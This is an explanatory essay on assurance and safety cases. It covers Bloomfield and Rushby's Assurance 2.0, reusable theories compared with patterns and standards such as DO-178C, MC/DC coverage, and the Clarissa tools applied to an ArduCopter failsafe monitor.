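# Reusing established theories and pre-certified subcases in assurance arguments

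## Assurance cases and why parts of them recur

An assurance case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system has a stated critical property such as safety or security. When the property is safety, engineers usually call it a safety case. Companies write assurance cases for aircraft, railways, nuclear plants and offshore platforms, and a regulator or certifier reads them before deciding whether the system may go into service. Many of the arguments recur across systems, so specialists might be able to write and review those parts once for everyone else to reuse.

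The practice comes from British safety law. Until the mid-1970s, UK workplace safety law consisted of many prescriptive rules that legislators had added over some two hundred years in response to events. Stroud (2026), in *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future*, describes how the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 instead set a goal and left companies to show how they had met it. In 1988 a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people. Following Lord Cullen's report on the accident, offshore operators have had to submit a safety case showing that they have identified the major hazards and reduced the risk to people as far as is reasonably practicable. Most regulated sectors in the UK now use safety cases.

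Testing alone would take too long to show that a modern airliner is safe enough, since a catastrophic failure should happen no more than about once in $10^9$ hours of flight. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that if a system runs for $n$ hours without failing, and we know nothing else about it, it has only about a 50% chance of surviving another $n$ hours. Tests alone would therefore have to run for around 115,000 years, or for well over a century with a thousand copies running at once. Certifiers still approve aircraft because, even before testing, they have confidence that the design contains few or no critical faults. An assurance case sets out why that confidence is justified.

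### Claims, steps, evidence and doubts

A simple example from *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) shows the parts of an assurance case. An electrician has installed a new light, and somebody wants assurance that it works.

A claim is a true-or-false statement about a system or its environment. The top claim here is "the light is OK". An argument step connects it to three subclaims, that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are each OK, and includes a written justification of why the top claim follows from them. Each subclaim needs its own support, and the branches normally end in evidence (an observation, measurement or analysis). For the wiring, this could be a meter reading. Because the reading is not itself a claim, someone must state what it shows before it can enter the argument.

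The three subclaims do not quite get us to the top claim. If the power to the house is off, the bulb, switch and wiring may all be in perfect order and the room will still be dark. The author therefore adds a side-claim, which is an extra claim that must hold for the subclaims to entail their parent. In this case the side-claim is that bulb, switch and wiring are the only things that need considering. If $S$ is the side-claim, $C_1, C_2, C_3$ the subclaims and $P$ the parent, the step asserts

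$$(S \land C_1 \land C_2 \land C_3) \Rightarrow P.$$

Logically, $S$ is another subclaim. Authors draw it to one side because it is about whether the list of parts is good enough, while the other three are about parts of the light.

A defeater is a recorded doubt or counterclaim about a particular point of an argument. Someone looking at the light might object that the owner wants it to keep working, not just to work now. That defeater targets the side-claim, and the top claim has no support until it is resolved. The electrician could try to refute it by pointing out that the bulb is an LED and so will not wear out soon. That rules out one way the light could fail, but nobody has shown anything similar for the switch or the wiring, so the doubt remains and the case has to change. In the revised version, "OK" means that the light works now and should keep working for a specified time under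 a specified pattern of use, and the argument has one branch about the present and another about the future.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, use terms from philosophy to distinguish two kinds of defeater. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence is inadequate for its claim, while a rebutting defeater provides evidence that contradicts the claim. People writing an assurance case may also openly accept a doubt as a residual risk if they can justify why it is tolerable. They record doubts partly to spare later reviewers the same investigation and partly to counter confirmation bias, an obvious danger when they want the case to succeed.

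### Deductive steps and sound arguments

An argument step is deductive if the truth of its subclaims and side-claim guarantees the truth of the parent claim, and inductive if it only makes the parent claim likely. Current practice allows many inductive steps. In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, authors should make every step deductive where they can.

The most familiar step in a safety case is to list the system's hazards and argue that the design deals with each one. On its own this step is inductive, because a hazard missing from the list could still kill someone. To make it deductive, the author needs a side-claim that the hazard analysts have identified all the hazards and that the subclaims cover them in combination as well as singly. Combinations are easy to forget. For example, a design may rely on a mains-powered electric pump to fight fires. It may cope with a fire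 or a power cut alone, but fail when a fire causes a power cut.

To support the side-claim, the author would typically offer evidence that a competent team diligently applied a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. That doesn't prove the list is complete, and Bloomfield and colleagues concede that nobody can ever declare a hazard analysis perfect. But the doubt now has an explicit place in the argument, where a reviewer can find it and attack it. By contrast, in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) see an inductive step as containing an "anonymous doubt" that nobody has described specifically.

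Govier coined the term "natural language deductivism" to criticise the treatment of everyday argument as an approximation to logical proof, since people also use weaker forms of inference in ordinary life, often reasonably. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they are concerned only with assurance cases, where a gap in the reasoning may hide a safety flaw. This seems right, but an author can make any step deductive by adding a side-claim that nothing is missing, so a deductive step is worth only as much as the support for its side-claim. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves suggest adding such a claim as a placeholder while a case is unfinished.

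In logic, an argument is valid if the truth of its premises would guarantee its conclusion, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The premises of an assurance case are its individual steps, including those that introduce evidence. In Assurance 2.0, validity depends on the argument's structure. The steps must connect, there must be one top claim, every branch must end in something legitimate (such as evidence or a stated assumption), and the claim one step establishes must be exactly the claim the next step uses. Software can do most of this checking, but people have to judge soundness by reading each justification and deciding whether to believe it. If the only evidence for "the switch is OK" is a photograph of the switch, the argument about the light may be valid, but it is not sound.

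Nobody can know for certain that the premises are true, so Bloomfield and Rushby set a standard from epistemology, indefeasibility. The case's authors and assessors must have considered objections so thoroughly that they are confident no credible doubt remains that would change the decision. Much of the effort of meeting this standard goes into the justifications and side-claims.

### Two notations and five building blocks

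Authors usually draw these arguments as trees, with the top claim at the root and evidence at the leaves. Two notations are common. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) has nodes for claims, arguments and evidence. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has goals for claims, strategies for argument steps and solutions for references to evidence, along with nodes for context, assumptions and justifications. Its reference document is the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). The differences between the notations matter little here. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* treats claim trees, a close relative of CAE, as a simplified version of GSN.

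Both notations traditionally let an argument step take any form the author likes. Assurance 2.0 builds on CAE but allows only five kinds of step, called building blocks. In *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014) derived the blocks by analysing how real cases were put together, so the blocks describe existing practice as well as restricting it. The table applies each block to the light.

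| Block | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Gives a vague claim a more precise meaning | "The light is OK" becomes "it works now and should keep working for a specified time" |
| Substitution | Derives a claim about one property or object from a claim about another | "The bulb is an LED" supports "the bulb will last" |
| Decomposition | Splits a claim over a list, such as components or hazards | The light divides into bulb, switch and wiring |
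| Calculation | Computes or proves a value from other values | Failure rates for the parts give a failure rate for the light |
| Evidence incorporation | Ties evidence to the claim it directly supports | An inspection supports "the bulb is an LED" |

Evidence incorporation and substitution are often used together. Evidence incorporation supports a measured claim, such as "the bulb is an LED", which is close to what the inspector saw. Substitution then leads from that to a useful claim, such as "the bulb will last", which is what the observation means for the owner. In aircraft software, the measured claim might be that the tests reached a certain level of code coverage, and the useful claim that the code contains no unintended functions.

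To get from the measured claim to the useful one, somebody has to know, and be able to argue, that LEDs last a long time. That argument is the same for every LED in every house. The corresponding argument for software testing is much longer and takes an expert to write.

### Arguments that grow and repeat themselves

Real cases are far bigger than the one about the light, and can run to hundreds of pages. Bloomfield and Rushby count 71 objectives in DO-178C, the standard for airborne software. If someone recast the standard as an assurance case, each objective would roughly become a claim with its own evidence. Many of those claims would themselves cover long lists, such as every high-level requirement and its tests. *Safety Case Development*, an earlier account of practice, warns that the volume of low-level analysis in a large system can obscure the high-level argument.

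The size of an assurance case is a particular problem for assessors. Developers have to examine every part of the case, but an assessor has to understand why the system is supposed to be safe and then probe the parts that look weak. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a typical argument already hard to understand as a whole. They base this on experience rather than measurement, but most certifiers would probably agree.

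Part of the bulk comes from technical justification that authors write out inside the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby take an illustrative example from a tutorial by Holloway, in which a teenager asks his father whether his friend Tim may drive him to a game, and the father wants a case that Tim is a safe driver. Holloway's argument rests on four points: Tim meets the legal requirements, has had no accidents, has a reputation for driving safely, and has nothing going on in his life that might make him drive worse than usual. Justifying the choice of these four points and showing that they are sufficient would require accident statistics and a discussion of risk factors among young men who drive. Including all of this would swamp the argument about Tim, but without it the father has to take the list on trust. The case must presumably also cover Tim's car and the hazards of the route, which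 call for other kinds of expertise.

Software testing raises the same difficulty with more at stake. In their 2020 manifesto Bloomfield and Rushby consider a case in which random tests support a claim about reliability, as happens for some nuclear systems. The test results count for something only if the testing itself was sound. So the author inserts a step with "the test process is sound" as its parent claim, and three subclaims:

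- the test oracle, which is the means of judging whether each test came out right, is sound;
- the test procedure is sound;
- the software under test is the software that will actually run.

The side-claim is that these three cover all the threats to the soundness of the testing. It needs its own evidence, from something like a hazard analysis of the test campaign.

Each part is harder than it looks. Suppose the evidence for the oracle is that engineers validated it extensively against the previous version of the system. If the requirements have changed since then, even a little, that validation doesn't show how the oracle handles the changed requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the evidence has no value unless the author knows more about how the oracle works and which requirements changed. For the test results, "the system passed $N$ tests" is too weak a claim, because almost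 any system will eventually pass $N$ tests if failures along the way are ignored. The claim has to be that the system met $N$ successive demands without failure and that nobody observed any other failures.

A railway signalling case that relied on random tests would need the same subclaims and side-claim, and its author would have to avoid the same two traps, because none of this reasoning is specific to nuclear power. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that anyone who builds this step is in effect constructing a theory of sound testing, but ad hoc and inside a case about something else. They also suspect that a proper theory would have several more subclaims than their three, which casts doubt on the side-claim that there are no others. A reactor specialist writing the case may well not know what the missing threats are, and the assessor may not either.

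They recommend developing such theories (self-contained accounts of an assurance method) outside any particular case, so that specialists can review them and other authors can reuse them. The idea has some support outside their own group. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) includes using established theories among its rules of thumb for building an argument. The trouble with the oracle also suggests a limit to reuse. A good theory of testing would prompt every author to ask whether the requirements had changed since the oracle was last validated, but only someone who knew the system could answer.

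## What a theory is, and how it differs from a pattern or a standard

A theory, as Bloomfield and Rushby use the word, is a self-contained account of one assurance method or one kind of subsystem. It covers how the method works, which claims it can support and under what conditions, and why anyone should believe this. Specialists write and review the theory on its own, and assurance case developers then cite it to justify a single step, a series of steps or a whole subcase. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives static analysis as an example of a method. Its example of a subsystem is altitude hold, the autopilot function that keeps an aircraft at a chosen height.

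"Theory" here means something close to what a structural engineer means by the theory of beams, rather than a conjecture. The engineer applies the theory to each new bridge without proving it again, but she must check that the bridge's beams are of the kind it covers.

Most theories justify a substitution step. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the objects that such a step is about as models. A model is any description of the system from some point of view, so the requirements, the architecture and the source code are all models. A typical theory shows that if model $P$ has property $A$, then model $Q$ has property $B$, provided some side-claim $S$ holds:

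$$(S \land A(P)) \Rightarrow B(Q).$$

An argument usually changes only the property or only the model. An argument from "the source code never divides by zero" to "the executable code never divides by zero" changes the model, and its side-claim would have to be about the compiler. The argument from "the bulb is an LED" to "the bulb will last" changes the property.

### A theory of young men's driving

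In Holloway's example of Tim, the teenage driver, the case itself argues that its four topics are the right ones to consider, so the father has to judge that argument as well as the facts about Tim. If the case's author used a theory, that argument would move out of the case.

In Bloomfield and Rushby's approach, people who study young drivers would work out, separately from Tim's case, which observable facts show that a young man drives safely. These researchers might well arrive at the same four. The case about Tim then needs only one substitution step, with the four facts below it and "Tim is a safe driver" above. The written justification for the step is a reference to the researchers' theory. Side-claims cover whether the theory is credible (who wrote it, who reviewed it, whether others have accepted and used it) and whether it applies to Tim. The father still has to check Tim's licence,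 but he no longer has to decide whether the four facts are enough.

The same example shows how a theory differs from a model and from an evidence assembly. The model describes how young men drive, and the theory is the reasoning about that model. The evidence assembly is the package of facts about Tim, such as his driving record, along with where and when someone obtained them. For a software test campaign, the package would include the test suite, the oracle, the coverage tool and the exact versions of the requirements and code. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest binding the package with a cryptographic checksum so that nobody can later mix results from different versions.

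A template is a generic subcase with placeholders, such as an argument for "$x$ is a safe driver" in which the author replaces $x$ with "Tim". A theory doesn't need a template, and two cases with different structures can rely on the same theory. Bloomfield and Rushby want any template to come from the theory. Someone who starts with a plausible diagram and looks for reasons afterwards may never find out why it has four branches rather than five.

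The boundaries are not always sharp. Bloomfield and Rushby note that one could instead treat the four topics as hazards of young male drivers. The topics would then come from a hazard analysis, which counts as evidence assembly, and would enter the case as evidence. Either way, the detailed work stays outside the argument.

In the example, accident statistics might show that young men with these four characteristics rarely crash, but they can't show that Tim won't. For the step to be deductive, the top claim must be weaker, perhaps that Tim's chance of an accident is below some figure. Assurance 2.0 allows claims about probabilities, but the side-claim must then also state that Tim resembles the young men in the statistics. Any theory based on data about a population has the same problem.

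### From test coverage to "no unintended functions"

Bloomfield and Rushby's other example is a measure of software testing called modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. DO-178C requires it for Level A software, whose failure could have the worst consequences. Engineers write tests from the requirements, then check how much of the code those tests exercised. At Level C, the tests must execute every statement. At Level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At Level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

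Suppose a warning horn should sound if the landing gear is up and either the aircraft is low or its flaps are set for landing. That is one decision with three conditions:

$$\text{gear up} \land (\text{low} \lor \text{flaps set}).$$

Four tests are enough for MC/DC.

| Test | Gear up | Aircraft low | Flaps set for landing | Horn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | sounds |
| 2 | no | yes | no | silent |
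| 3 | yes | no | no | silent |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | sounds |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the landing gear, and the horn sounds in one but not the other, so the gear affects the horn by itself. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for altitude, and tests 3 and 4 for the flaps. Tests 1 and 2 would have been enough for Level B, because they cover both outcomes, the horn sounding and not sounding. But if the programmer had forgotten the flaps, both of those tests would still pass, while test 4 would fail.

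Testing every combination would take only eight tests here, but with ten conditions it would take 1,024, whereas MC/DC often needs only eleven. According to Holloway's *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, the committee that wrote the previous edition, DO-178B, wanted engineers to explore all the logic in the most critical software but recognised that exhaustive testing was impractical. It settled on MC/DC, a method from hardware testing that three aircraft programmes had already tried on software.

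Besides measuring how thorough the tests are, coverage analysis can help reveal unintended functions. Suppose a programmer adds a fourth condition that silences the horn whenever a maintenance flag is set, and forgets to remove it. The requirements don't mention the flag, so no test written from them sets it, and all four tests pass. But the coverage analysis shows that no test has made the flag change the outcome. Somebody then has to explain why. A test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong there.

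This only works if the tests come from the requirements. An engineer could achieve full coverage by looking at the code, seeing the flag and writing a test just to exercise it, without anyone asking what the flag was for. This is why Holloway is scathing about people who talk of "MC/DC testing". Under DO-178C, MC/DC is a way of checking the requirements-based tests, not a kind of test.

A theory of MC/DC would explain all of this once. *CLARISSA*, a paper by Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues about software tools for Assurance 2.0, sketches one called "MC/DC Testing Theory". A substitution step leads from the measured claim that the code has excellent MC/DC coverage to the useful claim that the code contains no unintended function. A precondition is that the requirements-based tests are complete. Anyone using the theory must supply the tests at several levels, an analysis showing that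 they cover the requirements, and the results of the code coverage analysis. The side-claim is that good coverage and the absence of unintended functions are equivalent.

That equivalence looks too strong. The code that sounds the horn might also overwrite a stored altitude. The tests would execute that code and achieve complete coverage, but nobody would notice the overwrite unless a test happened to check the stored altitude. The official explanatory material that Holloway quotes describes coverage only as a means to support a demonstration that there are no unintended functions. Bloomfield and Rushby sometimes give a narrower useful claim, that there is no unreachable code. This follows almost directly, because code that a test has executed must be reachable. A theory would need further evidence to support the wider claim, perhaps from tracing each piece of code to a requirement. Reviewers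 of an MC/DC theory should insist on settling this once, rather than leaving every project to settle it separately.

### Patterns, modules and macros

Safety engineers had reusable arguments long before Assurance 2.0. *A PRISMA-Driven Bibliometric Analysis of the Scientific Literature on Assurance Case Patterns* (2024) credits the idea to Kelly, who borrowed it from software design patterns. Kelly and McDermid published an account of safety-case patterns in 1997. A pattern is a model argument, drawn from successful earlier cases, with placeholders for the details of the new system. GSN has extra symbols for patterns, which let an author mark a branch as optional or repeatable (for example, once for each hazard), or leave an element abstract for a later author to fill in.

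GSN also has modules, which package part of an argument so that other parts can cite its conclusions without reproducing it. A module stays separate but usually concerns one particular system, while a pattern is generic but normally gets copied into the case. A theory with a template is generic like a pattern and separate like a module, and it also includes the technical reasons for believing the argument.

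Bloomfield and Rushby explain the difference in programming terms. A programmer writes a subroutine once and calls it wherever it is needed, while a macro is text that the computer copies into the program at each place of use. They see their templates as subroutines, and say that other people treat templates as macros. On the macro view, a template is just a diagram. Once an author has filled it in, it becomes an ordinary part of the case, which the author has to justify and the assessor has to review like any other part.

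Kelly and McDermid's patterns came with written notes on their purpose and when to use them, so they were never only diagrams. In *Enabling Theory-based Continuous Assurance*, Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues call theories similar in spirit to GSN patterns and to Assurance Case Templates, which they describe as a more generic variant. The advantages they claim for theories are mostly in rigour. For example, whoever writes a theory lists the known doubts about the method as defeaters, and anyone who applies it must refute each one or justify accepting the risk. Varadarajan and colleagues are comparing their own tools with other people's, and a pattern could probably include such a list too.

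The more important difference is how much the assessor has to review. Suppose a template has 20 steps and a case uses it for five components. An assessor who treats the template as a macro has 100 steps to review, while one who treats it as a subroutine checks only the five applications, because other people have already reviewed the 20 steps. In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, the template then belongs to a "pre-certified" theory, and the assessor can concentrate on the choice of theories and the reasoning that joins them. A list of the theories can also serve as a summary of the case, and software can assemble parts of a case from a library of theories.

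This depends on the assessor accepting the earlier review. Bloomfield and Rushby expect assessments of widely used theories to become generally accepted over time, which seems closer to how a textbook method gains acceptance than to certification by a regulator. When a theory is new, or the assessor doesn't know its reviewers, the assessor has little choice but to read all the steps.

In their later summary, Bloomfield and Rushby allow authors to either expand a theory in place, like a macro, or refer to it, like a subroutine. In their 2024 paper on confidence, assessors review an expanded subcase as part of the main argument, whereas a separately assessed subcase appears only as its top claim, much as a mathematician cites a lemma without repeating the proof.

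But where the steps appear doesn't determine who has reviewed them. An author might expand a theory so that an assessor can see it with the system's details filled in. There seems no reason to discard the earlier review if the copy matches the reviewed original, but that review no longer covers any step the author has altered to suit the system.

### Should standards bodies publish theories?

Bloomfield and Rushby's summary includes the line "Standards bodies should deliver theories not guidelines." They don't argue for it there, but the complaint behind it is clear from their work with others. Varadarajan and colleagues accept that process standards such as DO-178C have a proven track record and make clear what everyone has to do. They object that developers can't see the reasons for the requirements, while regulators know much less than developers about the design. Both sides can agree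 that a developer has complied without knowing how much confidence that justifies, and a developer with a better method has trouble showing that it is better.

The best reply from the standard's defenders is that it works. In 2012, after about two decades of DO-178B, Holloway wrote that nobody had attributed a fatal commercial aircraft accident to a software error. Software had also made flying safer. For example, ground proximity warning systems had nearly eliminated accidents in which pilots flew a working aircraft into the ground. This was before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which flight-control software pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. But critics of that software have focused more on how Boeing specified and assessed the function than on coding mistakes.

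This distinction matters because DO-178C takes the safety requirements as given. In Holloway's reconstruction of its implicit argument, a separate process has already identified everything the software must do for the aircraft to be safe, so software that meets its requirements is safe. If the requirements are wrong, a team can satisfy DO-178C and still produce dangerous software.

Holloway also thinks critics exaggerate how prescriptive the standard is. The committee avoided imposing a development method, and the activities in the standard are ways of meeting its objectives. A developer may use different activities if the certification authority agrees. This is fair, but to judge whether an alternative is as good, the authority needs to know what the original activity was for, and DO-178C gives very few reasons. A companion document, DO-248C, now includes a rationale, but it is thin in places.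 For example, it explains the requirement for statement coverage at Level C by saying that the committee "deemed" this satisfactory.

Coverage analysis shows why the reasons behind an objective matter. Holloway found three purposes for it in the official documents: to check that the requirements-based tests were thorough, to show that engineers had verified the code structure to the degree the software's level demands, and to help show that there are no unintended functions. A developer who wants to replace coverage analysis with a mathematical proof that the code meets its requirements needs to know which of these purposes the proof has to achieve. The proof might make the thoroughness of the tests less important but still fail to rule out an unintended function, such as a forgotten maintenance flag. The developer could work this out from a good theory of coverage, but not from the objective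 alone.

NASA researchers have tried to recover the missing argument for the whole standard. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) writes out the assurance case implied by DO-178C for all four levels that carry objectives. It reports that a case-based alternative to the standard seemed feasible, and that its warrants were difficult to discern. A warrant is the reason a conclusion follows from its evidence, and a theory is meant to provide that reason. An ordinary developer is unlikely to discern the warrants more easily than two specialists with the Federal Aviation Administration's support.

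So Bloomfield and Rushby are right that something is missing, but it is less clear that theories could replace the guidelines. The safety record reflects DO-178C as a whole, including the safety process around it and the people who apply it, so it doesn't show that any single objective is justified. A set of separate theories would start without that record, and someone would also have to show that the theories fit together. The example case in the CLARISSA paper, for drone software, used four theories, compared with the 71 objectives in DO-178C, and Varadarajan and colleagues were still exploring how to detect conflicts between theories used in the same case.

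Committees may also find it easier to agree on a requirement than on the reasons for it. The MC/DC requirement was a compromise, and members could have accepted it for different reasons. If they had needed to agree first on a theory of why it was sufficient, they might have produced a better requirement or gone years without producing any.

A standards body could avoid most of this by publishing theories alongside its objectives, starting with the objectives that developers most often want to meet without the usual activities. Developers happy with those activities could carry on as before, and anyone proposing an alternative would know which claim it had to support.

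## Applying a theory to a particular system

Before a project can use a published theory, someone must connect it to the project's own system. This work is called instantiation. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate it with a theory about requirements written in CLEAR, a notation from Honeywell with its own software tools. The top claim of the theory's template is "requirements for $x$ are correct". They apply the theory to the Advanced Failsafe Monitor (AFS), a safety monitor for an autonomous quadcopter called ArduCopter.

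### Filling in the template

The author first replaces $x$ with "ArduCopter AFS" in the top claim and wherever else it appears in the template. Software can check this substitution. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong et al., 2024) describes a check in which the theory fixes the property, here "correct", and leaves the object and its environment open. The author declares in advance which objects belong to which types, then picks one of the right type. The check stops her from quietly weakening "correct" to "consistent", or from putting a test report where the template needs a set of requirements.

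The next item is the precondition, "requirements for $x$ are written in CLEAR". Authors check preconditions first, to avoid wasting effort on a theory that can't apply. If half the AFS requirements turned out to be in ordinary English, the theory wouldn't cover them. Someone could translate them into CLEAR, but the case would then need a further claim that the translation preserves their meaning, and the author would have to support that claim in some other way.

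The author then supplies the evidence. A theory's definition lists only the kinds of evidence needed, and Varadarajan and colleagues treat each kind as an obligation for anyone applying the theory. For example, the CLEAR theory might call for a tool report showing that no two requirements conflict. The author would attach the report for the AFS, along with the versions of the tool and the requirements.

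The author must also support the template's side-claims. One might be that the CLEAR tools can analyse every kind of requirement in the set. If the tools handle timing badly, that could be a problem for a failsafe monitor, which may have to act only after a signal has been missing for several seconds. When she can't support a side-claim, the problem may be her choice of theory rather than the requirements.

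Finally, she answers the doubts listed in the theory as defeaters. One such doubt might be that some hazard has no requirement to address it. A tool can find every conflict among the requirements it is given and still not detect that one is missing. She could refute the doubt with a hazard analysis that traces each hazard to a requirement, or concede it and justify accepting the risk. Varadarajan and colleagues want evidence in both cases. They count the evidence, the matching of types and the settling of defeaters as postconditions. An application of the theory succeeds only when all the preconditions and postconditions hold.

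Some templates also offer a choice of arguments. In Bloomfield and colleagues' electric light example, the author can show that a bulb will last either because it is an LED or because its label gives a life of 10,000 hours. The author develops whichever branch fits the installed bulb.

They know of no other place in a positive argument where "or" is appropriate. If either of a system's two redundant parts is enough for safety, an author who could choose which case to argue might cover only the one in which the first part works, although nobody knows in advance which part will work. She would also miss the case in which both work and interfere with each other.

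### What the assessor can skip

An assessor who accepts the earlier review of the CLEAR theory need not reread the theory's internal argument that requirements meeting its conditions are correct. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the assessor must still check the theory's provenance, its suitability to the context, the relevance and weight of the evidence, and the "glue logic" that joins this subcase to the others.

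Honeywell created CLEAR and led the Clarissa project, which developed the tools for Assurance 2.0. An assessor might therefore reasonably want to see a review of a CLEAR theory by someone outside the company.

Suitability and evidence both depend on the details of the AFS. A clean report from the tools is good evidence that the requirements don't conflict, but it has little weight as evidence that they are complete. (Bloomfield and Rushby judge weight with confirmation measures, which assess how much the evidence supports a claim.)

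Glue logic is easy to overlook because it belongs to no single theory. *Consistent Logical Automated Reasoning for Integrated System Software Assurance (CLARISSA)*, a set of slides from the project, outlines a second theory that uses CLEAR. A tool called Text2Test generates test cases from the CLEAR requirements, and engineers run the code against them. The results support the claim that the implementation conforms to its requirements. Together, the two theories seem to show that the software does the right thing, since its requirements are correct and the code meets them.

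But this follows only if both subcases are about the same version of the requirements and the same operating conditions, and somebody has to check that in the main case. Both subcases also depend on CLEAR, so a flaw in how the tools interpret the notation could undermine both.

How much work the assessor saves therefore depends on which questions are hardest. For a failsafe monitor, the hardest is probably whether the requirements leave something out, which the earlier review of the theory can't settle.

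### What a defeater does to a claim

The Clarissa tools can translate an argument into a logic program, a list of facts and rules from which a computer works out what follows. Bloomfield and colleagues give the rule for an ordinary argument step:

```
parent_claim :- subclaims, sideclaims, -defeater
```

The symbol `:-` means "holds if", the commas mean "and", and the minus sign means "it is false that". So the parent claim holds if its subclaims and side-claims hold and its defeater is false. If nobody has raised a doubt about the step, the translation omits the last term.

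Each claim is true, false or unsupported, where unsupported means nobody has established it either way. The table applies the rule to the doubt that some hazard has no requirement, assuming all subclaims and side-claims are true.

| What the author finds | Defeater | "Requirements for ArduCopter AFS are correct" | What she does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every hazard has a requirement (doubt refuted) | False | True | Keeps the doubt on record, with its answer |
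| No requirement covers loss of the GPS signal (doubt confirmed) | True | Unsupported | Adds the requirement, and perhaps changes the monitor |
| Nobody has finished the investigation (doubt unresolved) | Unsupported | Unsupported | Finishes the investigation |

When the author confirms the doubt, the rule treats the claim about the requirements only as "unsupported", although most people would call the requirements incorrect. This is because many defeaters weaken the reasons for a claim without showing that it is false. A confirmed doubt and an unresolved one therefore have the same effect on the parent claim, and an assessor has to look at the defeater itself to tell them apart. Because every step needs all its subclaims, one open doubt about the AFS requirements can leave the top claim of the whole case unsupported.

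The minus sign is a strong form of "not", which requires someone to show that the doubt is unfounded. The programming language also has a weaker form, which holds whenever nobody has proved a statement. If the rule used that form, a doubt that no one had looked into would count as no doubt.

This makes doubts hard to refute. Suppose the electrician responds to the earlier doubt about whether the light will keep working by showing that the bulb, the switch and the wiring will all last. Under the rules, the doubt is then unsupported but not false, so it still blocks the top claim. Rebutting every known argument for a doubt doesn't refute it, because there may be another argument that nobody has thought of.

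The electrician needs an exact defeater, a claim that directly negates the doubt. Here the claim would be that the light will keep working for the specified time, and it would need its own evidence. This seems the right standard for a safety case, although it means that an author who has answered every objection may still have more to do.

The rules are more lenient about accepted risks. When an author marks a defeater as a residual risk and justifies the decision, the program treats the defeater as false, as if the author had refuted it. The program also counts a measured claim as true whenever evidence for it is present, and leaves people to judge the quality of that evidence. It can therefore mark a top claim as "true" even when many of the reports are weak and the judgements about risk are generous. An assessor should probably read the list of accepted risks early.

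It isn't clear how much of this logic the tools supported at the time. Varadarajan and colleagues wrote in their 2023 paper that they had extended the tools to handle refutation at several levels, but Bloomfield and colleagues wrote in their 2024 report that the implementation did not yet support it.

### Building and checking cases with Clarissa

Clarissa adds its functions to ASCE, Adelard's commercial editor for assurance cases. ASCE passes the translated case to the reasoning engine s(CASP), which can report why a claim holds or fails.

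The tools can also write parts of a case, which the project calls synthesis. In the guided version, an expert picks a claim and a theory, and the software builds the subcase, checks that the types match and adds the theory's listed defeaters. In a more automatic version, the software searches a library for theories that apply. Varadarajan and colleagues list five inputs:

- a top claim in a formal notation;
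- a description of the system and its documents, such as code, requirements and tests;
- the theories;
- possible defeaters;
- the available evidence.

The output is a diagram of the argument with an accompanying narrative. Varadarajan and colleagues hope to reduce errors, produce cases faster and remove needless variety between them. Removing that variety would help assessors most, because two cases that use the same theory would look alike wherever they do the same thing. Synthesis also prevents an author from forgetting to include a known doubt, though she must still answer it.

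The tools can generate a "theory view" for assessors, which lists the theories in a case and the models to which the author has applied them. One line might read "CLEAR theory, applied to the AFS requirements". The view gives an assessor a quick idea of the overall strategy, but it doesn't show whether the author has joined the theories correctly.

The tools need more than English sentences to check meaning as well as structure, so the author labels each claim with an object, a property and an environment. For example, "ArduCopter software is fit for purpose in its intended environment" has the software as its object and "fit for purpose" as its property. Murugesan and colleagues use these labels for several checks besides the type check.

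One check looks for contradictions, such as claims that something has no vulnerabilities and that it has residual security risks. Another looks for missing support. In the ArduCopter case, a claim that the testing conforms to DO-178C needed three properties to be present: the tests cover the requirements, have passed, and achieve structural coverage of the code. A check for completeness required every assessment to be finished, and the engine reported that the case contained no statement that the security assessment was finished.

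They also test whether theories conflict. Their example is a case that combines a theory of requirements testing for Level C software with a theory of code coverage for the more critical Level A. Each theory may be fine by itself, but using both suggests the case's author hasn't decided how critical the software is.

People have to write all these rules. The engine can detect that "no vulnerabilities" conflicts with "residual security risks" only if someone has written a rule for it, and it will miss conflicts if an author has used the wrong labels. Labelling every node by hand is tedious, so the team has tried using language models to extract the labels from the English, but Murugesan and colleagues describe that support as limited. They report positive feedback from authors and evaluators of assurance cases in avionics and nuclear power, but don't say how many real errors the checks found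 or missed, or how much time they saved.

### A simulated change to the code

In their 2024 paper for SASSUR, a workshop on safety and security assurance, Varadarajan and colleagues connected Clarissa to the Evidential Tool Bus, which tracks files and the analyses that depend on them. To show how the tools respond to a software update, they simulated one that made the code depend on log4j, a software library with a known security vulnerability.

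The tool bus detected the changed files and reran two analyses. The results of one, which used a static analysis tool called the Checker Framework, no longer supported a claim that the code had no resource leak. Other tools stored the new evidence. Clarissa's synthesis assistant then generated a short argument against the claim and attached it to the main case as a defeater.

This is useful because, on many projects, a failed analysis might sit in a log while the assurance case still contains the old conclusion. Here the case itself showed which claim was in doubt, so people knew where to start, though someone still had to decide what to do about it.

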